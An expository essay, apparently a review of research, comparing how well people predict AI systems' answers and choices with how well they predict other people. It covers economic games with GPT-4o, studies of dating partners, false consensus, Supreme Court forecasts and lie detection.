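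An answer about baby food from a human would suggest that the person wasn't listening. Dewey compares the user's question with a stock of prepared questions and returns the approved answer to the closest match, so a bizarre reply may come from a small mismatch in wording. Both groups were judging the same chatbot, and most of its answers were useful. But Dreyfuss and Raux don't show that strange mistakes are equally common in good and bad chatbots, so a parent who had never heard of Dewey may have been sensible to avoid it.

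A more recent experiment found much weaker effects. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward if it succeeded. More failures lowered the bids, from 27 cents after one to 21 cents after five. But bids averaged 23 cents when the failures were on simple diagrams and 25 cents when they were on complex ones, which is not a reliable difference.

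Simple failures did lower participants' stated expectations of AI slightly more, and after five failures they also lowered the bids of people who rarely read or watch anything about AI. The effect may be weaker because these participants saw ten results and a summary, while Dreyfuss and Raux's math judges saw only one result. A person who sees ten results can notice the tool's own pattern and has less need to assume it follows a human one.

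### Newer models

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans describes language models as highly competent in some areas and often wrong in others, with users finding it hard to tell which are which. This unevenness is usually called jaggedness. ChatGPT's flat record on the math problems is an example from 2023, and models have improved enormously since then. More recent evidence suggests that how hard a question is for humans now helps predict whether a model will fail on it, but how much it helps depends heavily on the task.

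*The Shared Word* (2026) compared people and language models on Dutch word puzzles. Models generally did better on puzzles that more people had solved. Aya Expanse 32B solved about 18% of the puzzles that all three human attempts had missed and 47% of those that all three had solved. GPT-5.6 Sol, a far stronger model, solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three attempts had missed, so anyone who expected it to fail on those would have been wrong about roughly 31 of them. The researchers checked these puzzles by hand and found no single cause.

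In language tasks, what is hard for people seems to match what is hard for models more closely in some cases than in others. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) found that sentence structures that are hard for people are also hard for models, though the gap between people and models varied by structure. For school and other tests, *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) cites studies in which much of the order from easy to hard was the same for models as for people, but the match varied widely across subjects and tests.

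*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) pooled results on language models that grade pupils' short written answers. The models did not do reliably better on questions where human graders agreed closely, so human agreement was not a reliable guide to where the models would succeed. Graders may disagree because a question is ambiguous, while a model may fail because of a child's spelling. Agreement is also somewhat different from difficulty, since graders can agree perfectly about a question that every pupil gets wrong.

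Better models also leave fewer mistakes to predict. If a model gets 98% of a set of questions right, a judge can beat the baseline of always guessing "right" only by spotting some of the other 2%, and how hard humans find a question may be a poor guide to so few mistakes.

### Whether users get better at it

In interviews for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), people who had at first expected ChatGPT to be highly accurate said they grew cautious after noticing errors. Most thought they could generally tell when it was wrong, especially on subjects they knew, but the interviews didn't test whether they could. Users can also be cautious without knowing where the errors are. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) cites earlier research in which people tended to decide that a model either can or cannot do something, with nothing in between.

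People's expectations of a model can also influence their ratings of it more than its performance does. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) found this by varying how capable the model was described as being while controlling which model people used.

The most direct test of whether experience improves predictions measured time rather than correctness. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 401 people to predict how long 24 short tasks would take, such as naming ten Olympic medalists. Another 836 people did the tasks, either alone or with GPT-4o. The predictions for working alone were off by less than three seconds on average, but the tasks took almost a minute longer with AI than predicted. The errors were just as large among people who used AI more often.

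That result compares frequent and occasional users at one point in time, so it can't show how anyone's expectations changed. It does suggest that using AI a lot is not enough. Dreyfuss and Raux's participants improved within 60 problems, but they found out immediately whether each answer was right, while someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject may never find out.

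## Predicting the choices an AI makes for its user

A math problem has a right answer, so people predicting ChatGPT's reply at least know what counts as success. But people also ask AI systems to make decisions that have no answer that is right for everyone, such as how much to give to charity or risk on an investment. The best choice depends on the user, so she needs some idea of what the AI will choose before she lets it decide for her.

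*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, the study by He, Shorrer and Xia that compared projection onto a chatbot with projection onto other people, also tested whether people have that idea. The 300 participants who predicted the chatbot's choices all lived in the United States. In January 2025, they made nine choices of their own for tokens worth a tenth of a cent each. They also predicted the chatbot's choice in a tenth problem that they hadn't faced themselves. Each prediction within 10% of the chatbot's average earned 100 tokens. Participants saw the chatbot's exact instructions but didn't know that it was GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI.

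| Problem | People's average choice | Average prediction for the AI | GPT-4o's average choice | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bet part of 100 tokens, with a 35% chance of getting back triple the bet | 32.0 | 36.5 | 11.8 | 0.15 |
| Bet part of 200 tokens, with a 50% chance of getting back 2.5 times the bet | 91.8 | 96.8 | 123.1 | 0.16 |
| Name the payment in 60 days that is as good as 150 tokens in 30 days | 300.5 | 282.3 | 174.9 | 0.15 |
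| Give part of 100 tokens to a stranger | 27.3 | 31.7 | 48.9 | 0.20 |
| Give part of 300 tokens to a stranger | 80.4 | 90.4 | 142.6 | 0.16 |
| Give part of 100 tokens to a stranger, who receives double | 28.9 | 32.6 | 64.0 | 0.11 |
| Give part of 100 tokens to a stranger, who receives half | 27.9 | 29.7 | 38.6 | 0.17 |
| Cooperate or defect in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% cooperate | 51% cooperate | 10% cooperate | 0.13 |
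| Guess two-thirds of the average guess, from 0 to 100 | 50.7 | 48.6 | 24.1 | 0.08 |
| Give part of 200 tokens to a stranger (prediction only) | – | 62.3 | 95.8 | – |

In this prisoner's dilemma, the two players each got 80 tokens if both cooperated and 70 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 90 and the other player got 60. So defecting earned a player 10 more tokens whatever the other did.

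GPT-4o's choices don't fit any simple idea of its character. It nearly always defected in the prisoner's dilemma, but when deciding on gifts, it gave a stranger about half of its user's money. Someone who expected it to look after its user would have been wrong about the gifts, and someone who expected it to be nice would have been wrong about the prisoner's dilemma.

### How far people adjusted for the AI

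The last column of the table shows what He, Shorrer and Xia call relative prediction accuracy:

score = 1 − |P − A| / (|P − A| + |P − H|)

P is the average prediction, A is the AI's average choice, and H is the average choice people made for themselves. The score is 1 if P matches A, 0 if P matches H, and 0.5 if P is equally far from both.

When people could give away part of 100 tokens, they gave 27.3 on average and predicted that the AI would give 31.7. The AI gave 48.9, so the prediction was too low by 17.3. It was only 4.4 tokens from people's own average, so the score is 1 − 17.3 / (17.3 + 4.4), or 0.20, meaning the prediction was a fifth of the way from what people gave to what the AI gave. This was the highest of the nine scores. The lowest was 0.08, for the guessing game, and all nine were below 0.5 even after allowing for sampling error.

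The score is too high in one case. People bet 32 tokens on the 35% gamble and expected the AI to bet 36, but it bet only 12. They adjusted in the wrong direction from their own bet, yet their prediction still scored 0.15 because the formula measures distance and ignores direction.

The prisoner's dilemma result is perhaps the most surprising. People expected the AI to cooperate about half the time, almost as often as they cooperated themselves. Yet they say that AI is driven by reason far more than humans are, and defecting was the rational choice, at least for a player who only wanted tokens.

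About 11% of participants copied text from the page during the study, possibly to paste it into a chatbot, and their errors were roughly 15% smaller than other participants'. Excluding them lowers the score for the 100-token gift from 0.20 to 0.17.

The accuracy of people's predictions also depended on which AI they were predicting. The researchers gave the same problems to three other models, and their answers varied widely. Out of 100 tokens, GPT-4o-mini gave 31, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave 89 and Gemini 1.5 Flash gave none. The average prediction of 31.7 was almost exactly right for GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model from the same company. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o-mini cooperated 93% of the time and Gemini 1.5 Pro never did. Participants who didn't know which model they were predicting could hardly have got these right, so a guess in the middle was sensible.

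That explanation doesn't work for every problem. All four models made much more patient choices than people expected. They set the amount needed to wait another month at between 150 and 224 tokens, while the average prediction was 282. In the guessing game, all four guessed between 22 and 34, while the average prediction was 49. On these two problems, people seem to have misjudged the models of the time in general.

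GPT-4o also had to answer without reasoning first. The researchers averaged the probabilities it gave to its possible first words over 100 runs. Newer models usually reason before they answer and may choose quite differently, so the low scores are weak evidence of how well people would predict a model released in late 2026.

### Expecting the AI to share one's tastes

He, Shorrer and Xia distinguish anthropomorphic projection, in which people on average expect the AI to choose much as humans do, from self-projection, in which each person expects it to choose as they would themselves. They separate the two because people could project their own tastes onto the AI and still be right on average. If generous people expect it to give too much and stingy people expect it to give too little, their errors may cancel out.

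In all nine problems, people who chose a higher number themselves also predicted a higher number for the AI. The slope of this relationship, ρ, ranged from 0.15 in the prisoner's dilemma to 0.49 in the problem where the gift doubled.

This could be because participants remembered their earlier answers and typed them in again. The tenth problem tested this by asking for a prediction about giving from 200 tokens, a choice no participant had made. Each extra token people had given from 100 went with an extra 0.85 tokens in their prediction for 200, or 0.42 when scaled to 100 tokens. Choices about giving accounted for 11% to 18% of the variation in these predictions, while choices about betting accounted for at most 4%. So people weren't just typing high or low numbers throughout, though some may have remembered giving, say, 30 out of 100 and doubled it.

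Experience with AI didn't seem to help. People who used it at least two days a week, or paid for it, projected about as much as everyone else, and their predictions were no more accurate. This isn't very surprising, because someone who uses a chatbot to write emails doesn't find out how it would divide money with a stranger. People who thought AI decides much as humans do were about 8% more accurate than those who didn't. They may have had better reasons for their view, but the study can't establish this.

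### How a better AI can leave its user worse off

The researchers also modeled what happens when people with these beliefs decide whether to delegate, and found that a more aligned AI can do more harm than a less aligned one.

Suppose a woman wants to give a charity the right amount, which depends on how effective the charity is. She can give her usual amount, research the charity first, or let an AI decide. In the model, her loss is the square of the difference between what she gives and the right amount. If the right amount is typically $10 away from her usual gift, giving the usual amount leads to an average loss of 10², or 100. Research always finds the right amount, but it takes time, and the loss from that time varies from charity to charity.

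Now suppose the AI always gives $60 too much. With a score of 0.2, she expects an error of only a fifth of that, or $12, and a loss of 12², or 144. Since this is more than 100, she never uses the AI. Then the company improves the AI so that it gives only $40 too much. She now expects an error of $8 and a loss of 64, so she hands over the decision whenever research would cost her more than 64. Her real loss each time is 40², or 1,600, so the improvement has led her to use an AI that she would be better off not using.

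Self-projection causes a different problem. Suppose the AI gives exactly what would suit the average donor, and a man would ideally give $16 more. With a slope of 0.4, he expects the AI to cover 40% of the difference and fall short by only $9.60, for a squared loss of about 92. So he sometimes delegates, and loses 16², or 256, each time. Someone who would ideally give $17 more than the average donor expects a loss of about 104, so they never delegate and never lose more than about 100. In this model, having slightly more unusual tastes protects people from trusting the AI too much.

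Both results depend on users never learning from the outcome. A donor who saw the AI overshoot by $40 every time would presumably stop using it. The model applies to decisions that people can't easily check afterwards, and it assumes that they underestimate a new version's errors as much as they underestimated the old version's.

### Predicting people in the same problems

The other 300 participants, who predicted people instead of the chatbot, took part in September 2025. The researchers' preregistration, *Beliefs about Generative Artificial Intelligence in Economic Decisions* (2025), included the tests of projection onto AI but not this comparison.

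On average, people predicted other people's choices well. They expected others to give 23.9 tokens out of 100, and the true average was 20.1. They expected 56.3% to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, and 55.3% did. The table puts all nine problems on a scale from 0 to 100 and averages the errors, using the reported averages and standard deviations (a measure of spread). One judge's typical error is the square root of her average squared error, which gives large misses extra weight.

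| | Average person | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error of the group's average prediction | 2.3 | 24.6 |
| Typical error of one judge | 21.5 | 36.1 |
| Error from always answering with the middle of the scale | 17.9 | 20.5 |

A single judge predicted people less than twice as well as GPT-4o. The top row shows a more than tenfold difference because it combines the predictions of 300 judges, whose errors largely cancelled out. A single judge would have been more accurate for both people and GPT-4o by choosing the middle of the scale every time.

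The judges who predicted people may not have known more about their target than the judges who predicted the AI. When predicting a gift out of 100 tokens, each group guessed, on average, about 4 tokens more than the group itself gave. Judges seem to have made much the same guess for either target, and it was a good guess about people because it was based on people.

The second group was also older (44 on average, compared with 37) and gave away less, and the two experiments were eight months apart. He, Shorrer and Xia therefore put little weight on the difference in accuracy, though they suggest that people may, for now, be better at predicting humans than AI. Differences in age and generosity are unlikely to explain a gap this large. A better reason for caution is that the comparison covers only one AI model, GPT-4o.

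The participants predicted the average person's choices, which is much easier than predicting a particular person's. Gifts out of 100 tokens had a standard deviation of about 23, so many people gave well above or below the average of 20. If each participant had instead predicted the gift of one stranger picked at random, the typical error would have been about 31 tokens, the same as for GPT-4o's average gift. Across all nine problems, the typical error for a random stranger would have been about 36 points, almost the same as for GPT-4o. A single answer from GPT-4o would also have been harder to predict than its average, but the researchers don't report how much its answers varied. The experiment shows that people have a good idea of what humans do on average, but it doesn't show whether they can predict a particular stranger better than they can predict a machine.

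### AI as an opponent or partner

Other experiments have people play economic games with AI systems, but how people treat an AI doesn't always reveal what they expect from it. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, by Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, describes earlier experiments in which Americans expected an AI to cooperate about as much as a person would, but took advantage of the AI more often. Participants in Japan cooperated equally with both. People may therefore cooperate less with a machine because they feel less guilty about exploiting it, rather than because they expect it to behave differently.

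The guessing game is more revealing because a player's best number depends on what she expects the others to choose. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students played it in groups of three, first against two other students and later against ChatGPT and Claude. The students chose 29 on average against people and 23 against the models. Perfectly rational players would choose zero if they expected each other to be perfectly rational, and the share of students who did so rose from 4% against people to 15% against the models. Of the 11 students who chose zero against the models, six said the models could reason their way to it, and four expected the models to cooperate so that everyone would share the prize.

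Both models chose 50, which was higher than people chose, although the students had expected them to choose lower numbers than people. The mistake didn't hurt the students' results, since any number below 50 beats two opponents who choose 50. The evidence that the students expected the models to choose differently from people is also somewhat weak, because the students always played people first and may have been improving at the game. In the three sessions where they had already practiced on other versions of the game, the difference in their average choices was smaller and no longer statistically reliable.

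These models were from 2023. In the later experiment, GPT-4o's average guess was 24, so a student who had learned from this game to expect chatbots to guess 50 would have been far off about GPT-4o.

*Predicting the Machine* directly compared people's forecasts of human and AI behavior. In its first study, 794 people played a repeated public goods game, in which each player decides how much to put into a shared pot. They made larger errors when forecasting AI players than human ones. In a second study with 314 people, describing the AI as having intentions rather than as a mechanism substantially reduced those errors. The description improved people's first guesses but didn't change how they learned from results. Thinking of a machine as a person should help only when it behaves somewhat like one, as with the robots whose movements people could follow.

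Labeling a player as human or AI may not matter when people can't see what that player does. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, put 236 people into groups of four for a similar game. They told them that the fourth player was either a human or an AI, though it was always a simple program. Players saw only the group's total, and the label made no detectable difference to what they contributed or what they expected others to contribute. Any effect on contributions was smaller than 5 tokens out of 100.

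The best evidence on whether people can learn to predict an AI partner comes from a trust game. In *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*, Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues gave some players 10 points each round to keep or invest in one of two candidates. The investment tripled to 30 points, and the chosen candidate decided how many to return. Before choosing, investors could question both candidates. They also reported how much they expected back from each before seeing the result.

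In groups made up only of people, investors expected 12.8 points back and candidates returned 12.3. In other groups, a third of the players were bots running on GPT-4o, but the investors didn't know this. The bots returned 19.1 points on average, while investors expected 13.7. The bots also made people harder to predict. Investors' expectations of the human candidates were roughly accurate at first, but by the last round they expected 13.7 points and got 9.7. Jiang and colleagues think investors were crediting humans with the bots' generosity.

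In a second experiment, some groups saw a label showing which candidates were bots. Investors in these groups preferred people at first but came to prefer the bots after several rounds. By the tenth and last round, they expected 18.2 points from a bot, which was about 1.8 too low. They expected 13.4 from a human, while the humans had returned an average of 12.2 over the whole game. With a label and ten rounds of results, investors had lost most of their advantage in predicting humans over bots, at least when the bot was consistently generous.

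## Predicting what colleagues, friends and partners will do

Investors in the trust game were dealing with strangers, and He, Shorrer and Xia's participants only had to predict an average. But people who say that humans are easier to predict than machines are usually thinking of humans they know. A woman who has lived with her husband for ten years has watched him make thousands of decisions, so she should be able to predict him about as well as one person can predict another.

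Psychologists have tested such predictions among dating couples, roommates and the families of patients. People predict those close to them better than chance, but by a smaller margin than they think.

### What partners know about each other

Swann and Gill (1997), in *Confidence and Accuracy in Person Perception*, recruited couples who had been dating for three weeks to six years. One partner answered questionnaires about their self-esteem, their abilities, how much they enjoyed activities such as board games and cleaning, and their sexual history. The other, in a separate room, tried to give the same answers, then guessed how many had matched exactly. The table shows the results for the 57 couples who didn't live together (46 for sexual history).

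| Questionnaire | Exact matches | Matches the judge expected | Matches from random answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-esteem | 44% | 66% | 20% |
| Abilities | 30% | 52% | 10% |
| Activities | 29% | 59% | 14% |
| Sexual history | 36% | 61% | – |

Counting only exact matches is a harsh test, because a judge who predicts 6 when her partner answers 7 gets no credit. So Swann and Gill also measured how well the overall pattern of predictions matched the partner's answers, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The average ranged from 0.51 to 0.59 across the four questionnaires.

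They then compared each judge's predictions with the answers of somebody else's partner. The match fell to 0.28 for activities and abilities and 0.24 for sexual history. So about half of the judges' apparent knowledge of their partners would have applied to a stranger too, presumably because most students share some preferences, such as liking parties more than cleaning. For self-esteem, the match fell only from 0.59 to 0.49, so dating someone had added fairly little.

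So knowing people in general helps a judge predict someone they know nothing about, as it helped He, Shorrer and Xia's participants.

When a patient is too ill to choose a treatment, doctors ask relatives what the patient would have wanted. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviews 16 tests of how well they can answer. Patients said which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations, and relatives or other representatives predicted their answers. Across 2,595 pairs of patients and representatives and 19,526 answers, the predictions were right 68% of the time. They were no more accurate when the patient had picked the representative or when the two had discussed the patient's wishes beforehand.

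The 68% figure is hard to judge without knowing how many patients wanted each treatment. If 70% of them had wanted the treatment, a stranger who always said "yes" would have been right more often than the families. Representatives also seem to rely on their own wishes, which explain more of the variation in their choices than the patients' wishes do.

*Accuracy and Bias of Judgments in Romantic Relationships*, a review, gives a more favorable picture of close relationships by separating directional bias from tracking accuracy. A man who rates all of his wife's qualities a point too high is biased, but he may still know that she is more patient than she is tidy. The review concludes that partners tend to be biased in each other's favor and to track each other well. This is compatible with Swann and Gill's results, since a judge can get the pattern of answers roughly right and still get most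 of the exact answers wrong.

The tests may also have measured the wrong things. Someone can guess poorly how her boyfriend rates his own athletic ability and still know that he will be late for dinner. Gill and Swann (2004) argued in *On What It Means to Know Someone* that people mainly learn what they need to get along with each other. They found that group members agreed more about how one of them behaved in familiar settings than in unfamiliar ones.

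This is probably the best guide here to what colleagues know about each other. A manager who has seen an accountant react to 50 late invoices may be able to say how he will react to the next one, but have little idea how he would react to a bribe. Colleagues can also agree about someone and all be wrong. They do seem to have the advantage of seeing a person from outside. According to The Cornell Daily Sun (2005), the psychologist David Dunning said that subordinates, peers and superiors can often judge people much better than those people judge themselves. But people judge themselves so poorly that colleagues can do better without being very accurate.

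### Confidence grows faster than accuracy

Swann and Gill also followed 40 college roommates who did not know each other before the semester. The students predicted each other's answers at the start and again six weeks later. Their average confidence rose from 63% to 70%. The match between predictions and answers rose from about 0.42 to 0.47, an increase that could be due to chance. A larger study might have found some real learning, but the students clearly felt they had learned more than they had.

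Similarly, among the couples, people who were more involved in their relationship were more confident on every questionnaire but matched the pattern of their partner's answers no better. Confidence also predicted accuracy poorly, except for self-esteem, where the more confident judges were more accurate among both couples and roommates.

Swann and Gill think this happens because people become confident when they have a rich picture of someone, whether or not the details make their judgments more accurate. Suppose a man learns that his girlfriend gives to charity and goes to church. He may feel surer that she has had few sexual partners, because he thinks of all three as matters of "morality". If the number of partners she has had is unrelated to the other two, he has become more confident but no more accurate.

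Dunning had found overconfidence in a simpler task some years earlier. *The overconfidence effect in social prediction* (Dunning, Griffin and colleagues, 1990) reports five experiments in which people predicted which of two things a particular person would do, and how likely they were to be right. The questions covered hypothetical dilemmas, situations staged in the laboratory and everyday behavior. People were overconfident about every kind of target, including roommates, people they had just interviewed and complete strangers. The textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* puts the overconfidence in these experiments and a companion study at roughly 10 to 15 percent.

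To check whether judges believed the high confidence they reported, Dunning and colleagues let them bet on either their prediction or a game of chance. The judges' bets were consistent with their reported confidence.

Judges were most overconfident when they predicted that someone would do the less common thing. Say 80% of students would lend their lecture notes to a classmate, and a judge thinks her roommate is stingy. If stinginess is twice as common among students who would refuse as among those who would lend, it doubles the odds of refusal from 20 to 80 to 40 to 80, which is a one-in-three chance. If she predicts that her roommate will refuse, she will probably be wrong, even though her evidence is relevant. Stinginess would have to be four times as common among refusers to make refusing as likely as lending.

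The students in Kandul and colleagues' study were not overconfident about the human pilot, whose landings they predicted slightly better than they expected to. But they were judging a ship on a screen, and they had no stories about the pilot's character that could have made them feel sure.

### Legal experts against six facts

Lawyers who argue before the US Supreme Court have to predict how nine justices are likely to vote as part of their job, and they have years of written opinions to learn from. *The supreme court forecasting project* (Ruger, Kim and colleagues, 2004) collected forecasts from legal specialists and a statistical model for every case argued in the Court's 2002 term.

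The 83 specialists were mostly law professors, and 38 of them had clerked for a justice. They could read anything they liked before predicting whether the Court would affirm or reverse the lower court's ruling. The model used six facts about each case, such as which court it came from, who was appealing and whether the lower ruling was liberal or conservative, but not the legal arguments. Its predictions were based on patterns in the 628 cases that the same nine justices had already decided together.

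*Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making* (Martin, Quinn and colleagues, 2004) reports that the model predicted 75.0% of 68 outcomes correctly, compared with 59.1% for the experts. The experts did very slightly better on the votes of individual justices, at 67.9% to 66.7%.

Both results can be true because a single vote can decide a case. In a 5–4 case, an expert who gets only the deciding justice wrong has predicted 89% of the votes correctly but picked the wrong winner. The experts were worst at predicting Sandra Day O'Connor, who often held the deciding vote, and the model was much better at it. The experts did best on the most liberal and most conservative justices, whose politics are a better guide to their votes.

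The Supreme Court usually reverses most of the rulings it agrees to review, so both the experts and the model should be compared with a baseline of always guessing "reverse." That baseline would probably have beaten the experts and might have come close to the model's accuracy, which makes both results less impressive.

The experts had information that the model didn't use. The Court heard two cases that term about affirmative action at the University of Michigan, one on its law school and one on its undergraduate program. The six facts the model used were identical for both cases, so it predicted that O'Connor would vote to reverse in both, and it was wrong about the law school. Experts were also better on technical questions of court procedure. In one such case, all three experts correctly predicted that the justices would affirm 9–0, while the model predicted a 5–4 reversal.

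These results come from a single term, and Martin and colleagues warn that another group of experts might do better in another year. Still, they are good evidence that studying particular people closely doesn't guarantee good forecasts of them. Martin and colleagues think the experts gave too much weight to a few leading cases, while the model weighted every case equally. Someone predicting a friend may likewise give too much weight to one dramatic quarrel and overlook many uneventful evenings.

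### Taking oneself as a guide

When people don't know what someone will do, they often use projection, assuming the other person will do what they would do themselves. In 1977, Lee Ross, David Greene and Pamela House showed how strongly this affects people's predictions. For one experiment in *The "False Consensus Effect"*, they asked 80 Stanford students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a large sign with the words "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". The students could refuse without losing anything, and 60% agreed.

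Each student then estimated what percentage of the others would agree. Those who had agreed estimated 62% on average and those who had refused estimated 33%, so each group thought it was in the majority. If the students had used these estimates to predict one random student's choice, they would have been right 52% of the time on average, compared with 60% for always guessing "agree".

People also infer more about someone's personality from behavior that differs from their own. Students who had refused to wear the sign drew stronger conclusions about the personality of someone who agreed than about someone who refused. Students who had agreed drew about equally strong conclusions about both.

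Psychologists call the link between people's own choices and their estimates of what others will choose the false consensus effect, and it is well established. *False Consensus Effect*, by Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári, cites a meta-analysis of 115 tests that found a moderate effect. One cause is that people who choose differently may be picturing different situations. *Differential construal and the false consensus effect* found larger effects for vaguer questions, which leave more to the imagination. A student who pictures friends laughing along will wear the sign and expect others to, while one who pictures strangers staring will do neither.

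But is it a mistake? Suppose a student has no idea how many of her peers would wear the sign, so that every share from 0% to 100% seems equally likely. Her own decision is then a useful piece of evidence, because she is a student too. A standard rule of probability gives her best estimate:

estimate = (people known to agree + 1) / (people known to have decided + 2)

If she has seen only her own decision, this comes to 2/3 (67%) if she agreed and 1/3 (33%) if she refused. The real students said 62% and 33%, which is very close to what a perfectly rational person would say if she knew only her own choice, even though their estimates looked biased. The psychologist Robyn Dawes made a similar argument in 1989.

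This defense weakens as a judge learns more about other people. If she has already seen 20 others decide, her own choice should move her estimate by only about 4 points. In another of Ross and colleagues' experiments, 320 students read about choices such as whether to contest a speeding ticket, and those who chose differently gave estimates 17 points apart on average. The rule would produce that gap if each student had seen three other people decide. Stanford students surely knew more than three people, though they may never have seen any of them contest a ticket. For the "Repent" sign, the gap was 40 points, more than the rule would produce even for someone who had seen nobody else decide, but only 40 students were offered that sign.

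The social psychologist Brett Pelham notes that neither teaching people about the effect nor rewarding them for accuracy gets rid of it. That could mean the bias is hard to correct, or that people see no reason to give up a habit that usually serves them well. He also notes that the effect is stronger for people in the minority. Their predictions are less accurate too. The students who refused the sign were off by 27 points, compared with 2 points for those who agreed.

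Projection can work especially well between people who chose each other. Hoch (1987), in *Perceived Consensus and Predictive Accuracy*, considered how projection can help predictions as well as harm them, whereas psychologists had usually assumed that relying on oneself makes predictions worse. Kenny and Acitelli (2001), in *Accuracy and bias in the perception of the partner in a close relationship*, studied 238 dating and married couples and pointed out that a bias can sometimes lead to accuracy. A wife who assumes that her husband shares her views on money will often be right, because couples often do agree. But she will be wrong on the questions where they differ, and she may need a good prediction most on those questions.

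None of this gives people much reason to project onto a chatbot, though they do so almost as strongly.

### Assuming that people are rational

People also seem to treat others as more rational than they are. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng et al., 2025) discusses earlier experiments in which people saw someone choose between sets of objects and inferred what that person liked. The observers reasoned as if the person had chosen sensibly, although people often don't.

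Liu and colleagues tested whether language models make the same assumption. They used about 13,000 choices between gambles, such as $5 for certain or an even chance of $12. The second is worth $6 on average, so someone who only wants to maximize her expected winnings should take it. People followed this rule loosely, with a correlation of 0.48 between the rule and their choices. When GPT-4o reasoned before predicting what people would choose, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule. When asked to predict monkeys' choices instead, it gave less rational answers that were closer to what the humans had chosen.

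GPT-4o's conclusions about what someone liked correlated at 0.97 with the conclusions people drew. Liu and colleagues take this to mean that the models have learned how people expect each other to behave, rather than how they do behave.

The evidence about people comes from explanations of past choices, and people may be more realistic when they forecast a choice. For example, He, Shorrer and Xia's participants didn't expect others to play the prisoner's dilemma like economists. People may accept that humans in general are often irrational, but still look for a good reason when a particular person does something.

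The gambles also give some idea of how predictable choices are. Of the five language models that Liu and colleagues tested, the best had a correlation of 0.64 with the share of people choosing each gamble. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and other researchers have done better by training programs on the choices themselves. But even a forecaster who knew the exact share could only match the constant-guess baseline when predicting any one person. To do better, she would need to know how that person differs from the rest, and roommates and partners had less of that kind of knowledge than they thought.

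### Predicting a crowd and predicting one person

Some forecasts of human behavior are impressively accurate. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, used an experiment on anger at work in which 7,665 participants from 23 countries saw a man or a woman respond to an incident with or without anger. Participants then rated that person on six traits, including competence, warmth and dominance. Before the results were out, 119 researchers forecast how much anger would change each rating for each combination of the rater's gender and the rated person's gender, which made 24 effects in total.

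The average of the researchers' forecasts had a correlation of 0.87 with the results, and the average of 50 forecasts from GPT-4 had a correlation of 0.89. We can't conclude from these correlations alone that experts or machines can predict how people will react to an angry colleague.

Most of that accuracy comes from averaging. The typical researcher's forecasts had a correlation of 0.67, and the worst had one of −0.24. When 223 people from a university's participant pool made the same forecasts, the typical correlation was 0.49 in one group and 0.31 in the other, but the groups' averages reached 0.92 and 0.84 because individual errors largely cancelled out, as in He, Shorrer and Xia's experiment. By correlation, the amateurs' average forecasts were about as accurate as the experts', but their forecasts of the sizes of the effects were much further off.

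The task was also easier than it sounds, because the gender of the angry person and of the rater made little difference. The high correlations therefore mostly reflect knowing which of the six traits anger affects and in which direction. The researchers expected much more bias against angry women than the experiment found, and averaging their predictions couldn't correct this shared error.

The results were themselves averages over thousands of people. Suppose anger raises ratings of dominance by a d of 0.5, a medium-sized effect. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who saw the angry version will give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person who saw the calm version only about 64% of the time. A forecaster who knew the effect exactly would still be wrong about more than a third of such pairs.

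Someone wondering how her boss will react to an outburst is predicting one person and has nobody else's guesses to average with her own. Asking a few coworkers may improve her prediction a little. Individually, the Supreme Court experts predicted 59% of outcomes correctly, while their majority view was correct in 40 of the 61 cases where there was a majority, or 66%. But coworkers who have all seen the boss in the same meetings are likely to make the same mistakes.

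The difference between an average and a single case applies to machines as well. Lippert and colleagues asked GPT-4 to forecast each effect 50 times, and the standard deviation of its answers ranged from 0.13 to 0.64, depending on the effect. For some effects, one answer picked at random could easily have been far from the model's average. Asking the model the same question 50 times shows what it tends to say, but this method would not work with a boss.

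## Telling whether someone is lying

Swann and Gill's students had no reason to hide their answers, and their partners still guessed most of them wrong. A liar, by contrast, tries to mislead the person judging them.

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 studies in which 24,483 people tried to tell lies from truths without training or equipment. In a typical study, 41 judges each assessed 16 strangers, who spoke for about 52 seconds apiece. On average, judges were right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip.

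People recognized 61.34% of the truths but only 47.55% of the lies, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. This comes from truth bias, the tendency to judge statements honest more often than not. Police officers and other presumed experts also do only slightly better than chance overall.

Seeing the speaker's face seems to help very little. Judges who watched video without sound were right 50.5% of the time, compared with 53.0% for those who only heard the speaker and 54.0% for those who saw and heard the speaker. Experiments that compared audio alone with video and audio found no reliable difference. So a taxi passenger who watches her driver's face as he says the bridge is closed probably has little advantage over one who reads the same message on a screen.

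### When most people are honest

In 343 of the 384 groups of judges that Bond and DePaulo analyzed, exactly half of the statements were lies. Most people hear far fewer lies than that. The communication researchers Hee Sun Park and Timothy Levine worked out how accuracy changes with the mix, and Levine, in *Deception and Deception Detection*, describes their formula:

accuracy = truth accuracy × share of truths + lie accuracy × share of lies

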